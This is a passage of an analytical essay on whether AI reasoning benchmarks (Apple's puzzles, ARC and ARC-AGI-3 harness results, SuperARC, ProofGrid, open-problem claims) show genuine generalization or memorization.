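| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost zero |

The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, so none could have listed the moves for 15 disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models he tried could write one. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the scoring counted every failed attempt as a failure of reasoning.

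Lawsen's reply doesn't explain why the models had already collapsed at about ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. A small error rate on each move could explain much of that failure, as it does in other long tasks. But it can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, when the model could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has many worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and few to that version of the crossing, so familiarity seems to explain this failure better than length does.

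*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids such puzzles for a related reason. A solution to the Tower of Hanoi repeats one fixed pattern, so producing a long one tests bookkeeping more than reasoning.

### A new rule in every task

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) so that practice on one task would help little with the next. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to another grid. The tasks need only ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Real grids have two dimensions, but a single row can show the idea, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells.

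| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | `B B . . . G` | `. . . B B G` |
| Second example | `G . . R R R .` | `G R R R . . .` |
| Test | `. Y . . G` | ? |

The first example could mean "move the block three cells to the right", but the second rules that out. In both, the block slides until it touches the G, so the answer is `. . . Y G`. A solver has to find a rule that fits every example and is simple enough to apply to a new case, which is the right kind of inference according to the short-program theory.

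Language models did badly on ARC for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation in December 2024. ARC Prize (2025), which now runs the tests, describes this as the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorization. That slightly overstates the result because OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC tasks, although those tasks did not contain the rules in the hidden ones.

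A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reported that Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3% at launch. By the end of the year, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at $30 per task. Each task in the set can be solved by some people, but not necessarily by everyone. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt explained in a talk covered by AI Engineer that the team tested over 400 people and kept tasks that some of them had solved.

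Many of the gains in 2025 came from what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one task. The example grids make this possible because a proposed rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24% on its private tasks. That score isn't comparable with those of the commercial models, because competition entries are purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computation (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

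### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. A model receives no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so a model that tries everything at random scores poorly even if it eventually reaches the goal.

At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for people. A revised paper in April put the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each state of the game and carries out the model's moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

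Astra also scored 99.9% with different software, the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results for several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

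The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical player would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records of human testers that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, but it is evidently not a poor result by human standards.

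ARC Prize measured efficiency separately, by comparing the number of actions a system took on each level with the median for people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It reduced a game to its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, what each control did and the moves still to make. With a third harness that let it run programs, it wrote tools for particular games. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to what the compression argument predicts, since a short set of rules replaces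 a long record of observations. But the model built those rules during the game, so they are evidence of learning in context.

### Memory and practice

Both harnesses give the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but they differ in how much of its earlier reasoning it can use. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

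OpenAI had tested such changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official software at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out much of the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

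Neither change gives the model any information about a game's rules, and a human player also remembers the plan behind the last move. The Provider Adapter score is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can learn as people would normally use it. The Standard score is better for comparing models because every company's model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks that a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its own best Standard score by 34 points.

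Other software may help as much. Strands Agents, which makes open-source tools for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. This is the developer's own result, and developers can replay the public games and adjust their software to suit those games. A score on hidden games would be more convincing.

Practice on similar games is harder to assess than memorization. Hidden games prevent a model from memorizing solutions, but a company can still train it on thousands of invented games of the same sort. Games suit reinforcement learning because software can automatically check whether the player has won. ARC Prize's action count measures only experience within each game, whereas Chollet's formula also includes earlier training in the denominator. If Astra had practised heavily on similar games, its score would be strong evidence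 of skill at that type of puzzle, but much weaker evidence of its ability to acquire other skills.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the general objection that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for only one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's group, ARC Prize, calls Astra's results a major advance but doesn't claim the model is AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Even so, a model that can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer steps than most people is doing more than selecting from memorized tasks.

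### Short programs for short sequences

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tests the link between compression and intelligence more directly. The researchers agree that comprehension requires compression, but they think language models compress only statistical patterns and miss the programs that generate the data. If they are right, their objection applies to the third step of the argument, from better compression to structure.

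In the main test, a model receives 100 short binary sequences and must give a formula that reproduces each one. For 0101010101, "repeat 01 five times" is a real rule. A model could also list the positions of the 1s, which the researchers call an ordinal answer, or print the sequence itself. Real rules get full weight, ordinal answers get a tenth, and printed copies get a hundredth. The score also depends on how much each formula compresses the sequence.

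| System | Real rules | Ordinal answers | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' reference method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The researchers conclude that newer models have got worse at abstraction while improving on tests made for people. The table doesn't support that conclusion well, because GPT-4.5 found no real rules either, so GPT-5.2's failure to find any isn't a decline. It is also strange that 15 of the 28 language models got every sequence wrong, since copying out the sequence would have counted as correct, and a model that writes working software can print a short string. These models may have attempted real formulas and failed, or the prompt or the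 marking may not have suited them.

A deeper problem is that most short sequences have no short program in an ordinary programming language, so copying out the sequence is often the best available answer. The researchers' reference method, which scores 1.000 by design, uses a table of programs they have already run, all of them very short in the table's own language. As we saw with the library cards, the choice of language can determine the result when there is little data.

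Models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory of familiar sequences and leave these results out of the main score. Memory probably helps, but whole numbers also give more information about the rule. Few plausible rules produce 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, while a great many could produce any given five binary digits. SuperARC helps separate explaining a sequence from describing it, but its scores are weak evidence that current models can't find explanations.

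### Proofs with nothing to recall

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test, ProofGrid, uses formal logic whose letters have no meaning. For example, a model might have to prove C from "A or B", "A implies C" and "B implies C". It can assume A and derive C, then assume B and derive C. A program checks every line, so a lucky final answer gets no credit. Knowledge of geometry or number theory doesn't help. The rules fit in a short prompt and the proofs are a few pages at most, so running out of space can't explain the failures, as it did for some of the Apple puzzles.

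Models with similar scores in ordinary mathematics can be very far apart on such proofs.

| Model | MATH500 | Writing basic proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME competition, slightly ahead of o3, but on a harder set of proofs it scored 6% against o3's 22%. A strong mathematics score can evidently depend on familiar problem types, which is consistent with Chollet's argument. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both tests, so training on text doesn't necessarily produce this gap.

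Arkoudas and Batzoglou found rapid progress across the 24 models. The best systems do well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks, which require many interlocking choices or very fine detail, are far from solved. Models often had a sound plan for a proof but made an error in carrying it out. They also used inferences in their own proofs that they rejected when shown the same inferences separately. For instance, a model might conclude A from "A implies B" and B, although it would call that step invalid if asked. A model can evidently have a general rule available and still fail to apply it in the middle of a longer argument.

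### Questions nobody had answered

A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so unsolved problems in mathematics avoid the risk of leaked answers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved one from the 1970s, the cycle double cover conjecture. It states that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts, then some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. A correct proof would be a major result, but this is still a company's claim about its own model. It would become strong evidence if independent mathematicians or proof-checking software confirmed the proof.

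The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that the list showed as open. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which is useful but a different skill from solving the problems. Better evidence came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 produced a proof for problem 728 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a form that the proof checker Lean accepted. Mathematicians found no earlier proof of the same statement, though they found similar results with similar methods.

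Novelty is a matter of degree even in research. A theorem can be new even if its proof combines techniques that the training text explains many times. A new theorem is therefore better evidence of recombination than of invention, though the achievement isn't trivial, since human mathematicians also work mostly by combining known techniques. A company can also try many problems and announce only the successes, so we can't calculate a success rate from the number of solved problems unless we know how many the model attempted.

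Anthropic makes similar claims for Fable 5.2, which it says solved two open problems in theoretical physics. According to Anthropic's own system card, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the underlying model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data in scientific exercises with teams of specialists, but it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Because proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving, a model that misjudges novelty still needs a person to choose among its ideas.

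### How much experience people need

Ilya Sutskever, whose 2023 talk set out the compression argument, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that current models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, except that models get even more practice. He expected a student who also did well, but after only 100 hours of practice, to have the better career.

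By one common estimate, a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion, at least 10,000 times as many, and newer models train on far more. This comparison leaves out what the child sees and touches, and whatever evolution has built into the brain. It also leaves out that models learn things no teenager knows, such as the contents of medical journals in a dozen languages. But teenagers learn to speak, argue and follow the rules of a new game from a tiny fraction of the text a model uses.

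Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median tester, so it learns more efficiently than most people if we count only the game. This seems to contradict Sutskever, but the number of actions leaves out earlier training, which the number of words includes. Chollet's definition requires counting everything relevant, and by that measure Astra probably learns much less efficiently than most people.

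The first count matters more to someone with a new task, because the developer has already paid for pretraining and can spread the cost over millions of users. The second matters more where text is scarce, as in a young science or a trade that people learn by watching, because a company can't buy ten thousand lifetimes of experience in such a field.

Researchers could test how much a model's performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on earlier exposure to games by removing all games, and text about games, from a corpus and training a model on the rest. If that model learned the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly as quickly as Astra, its ability would have come from other subjects, which would be strong evidence of transfer as well as novelty. If it needed many more actions, much of Astra's apparent efficiency would have come from earlier practice.
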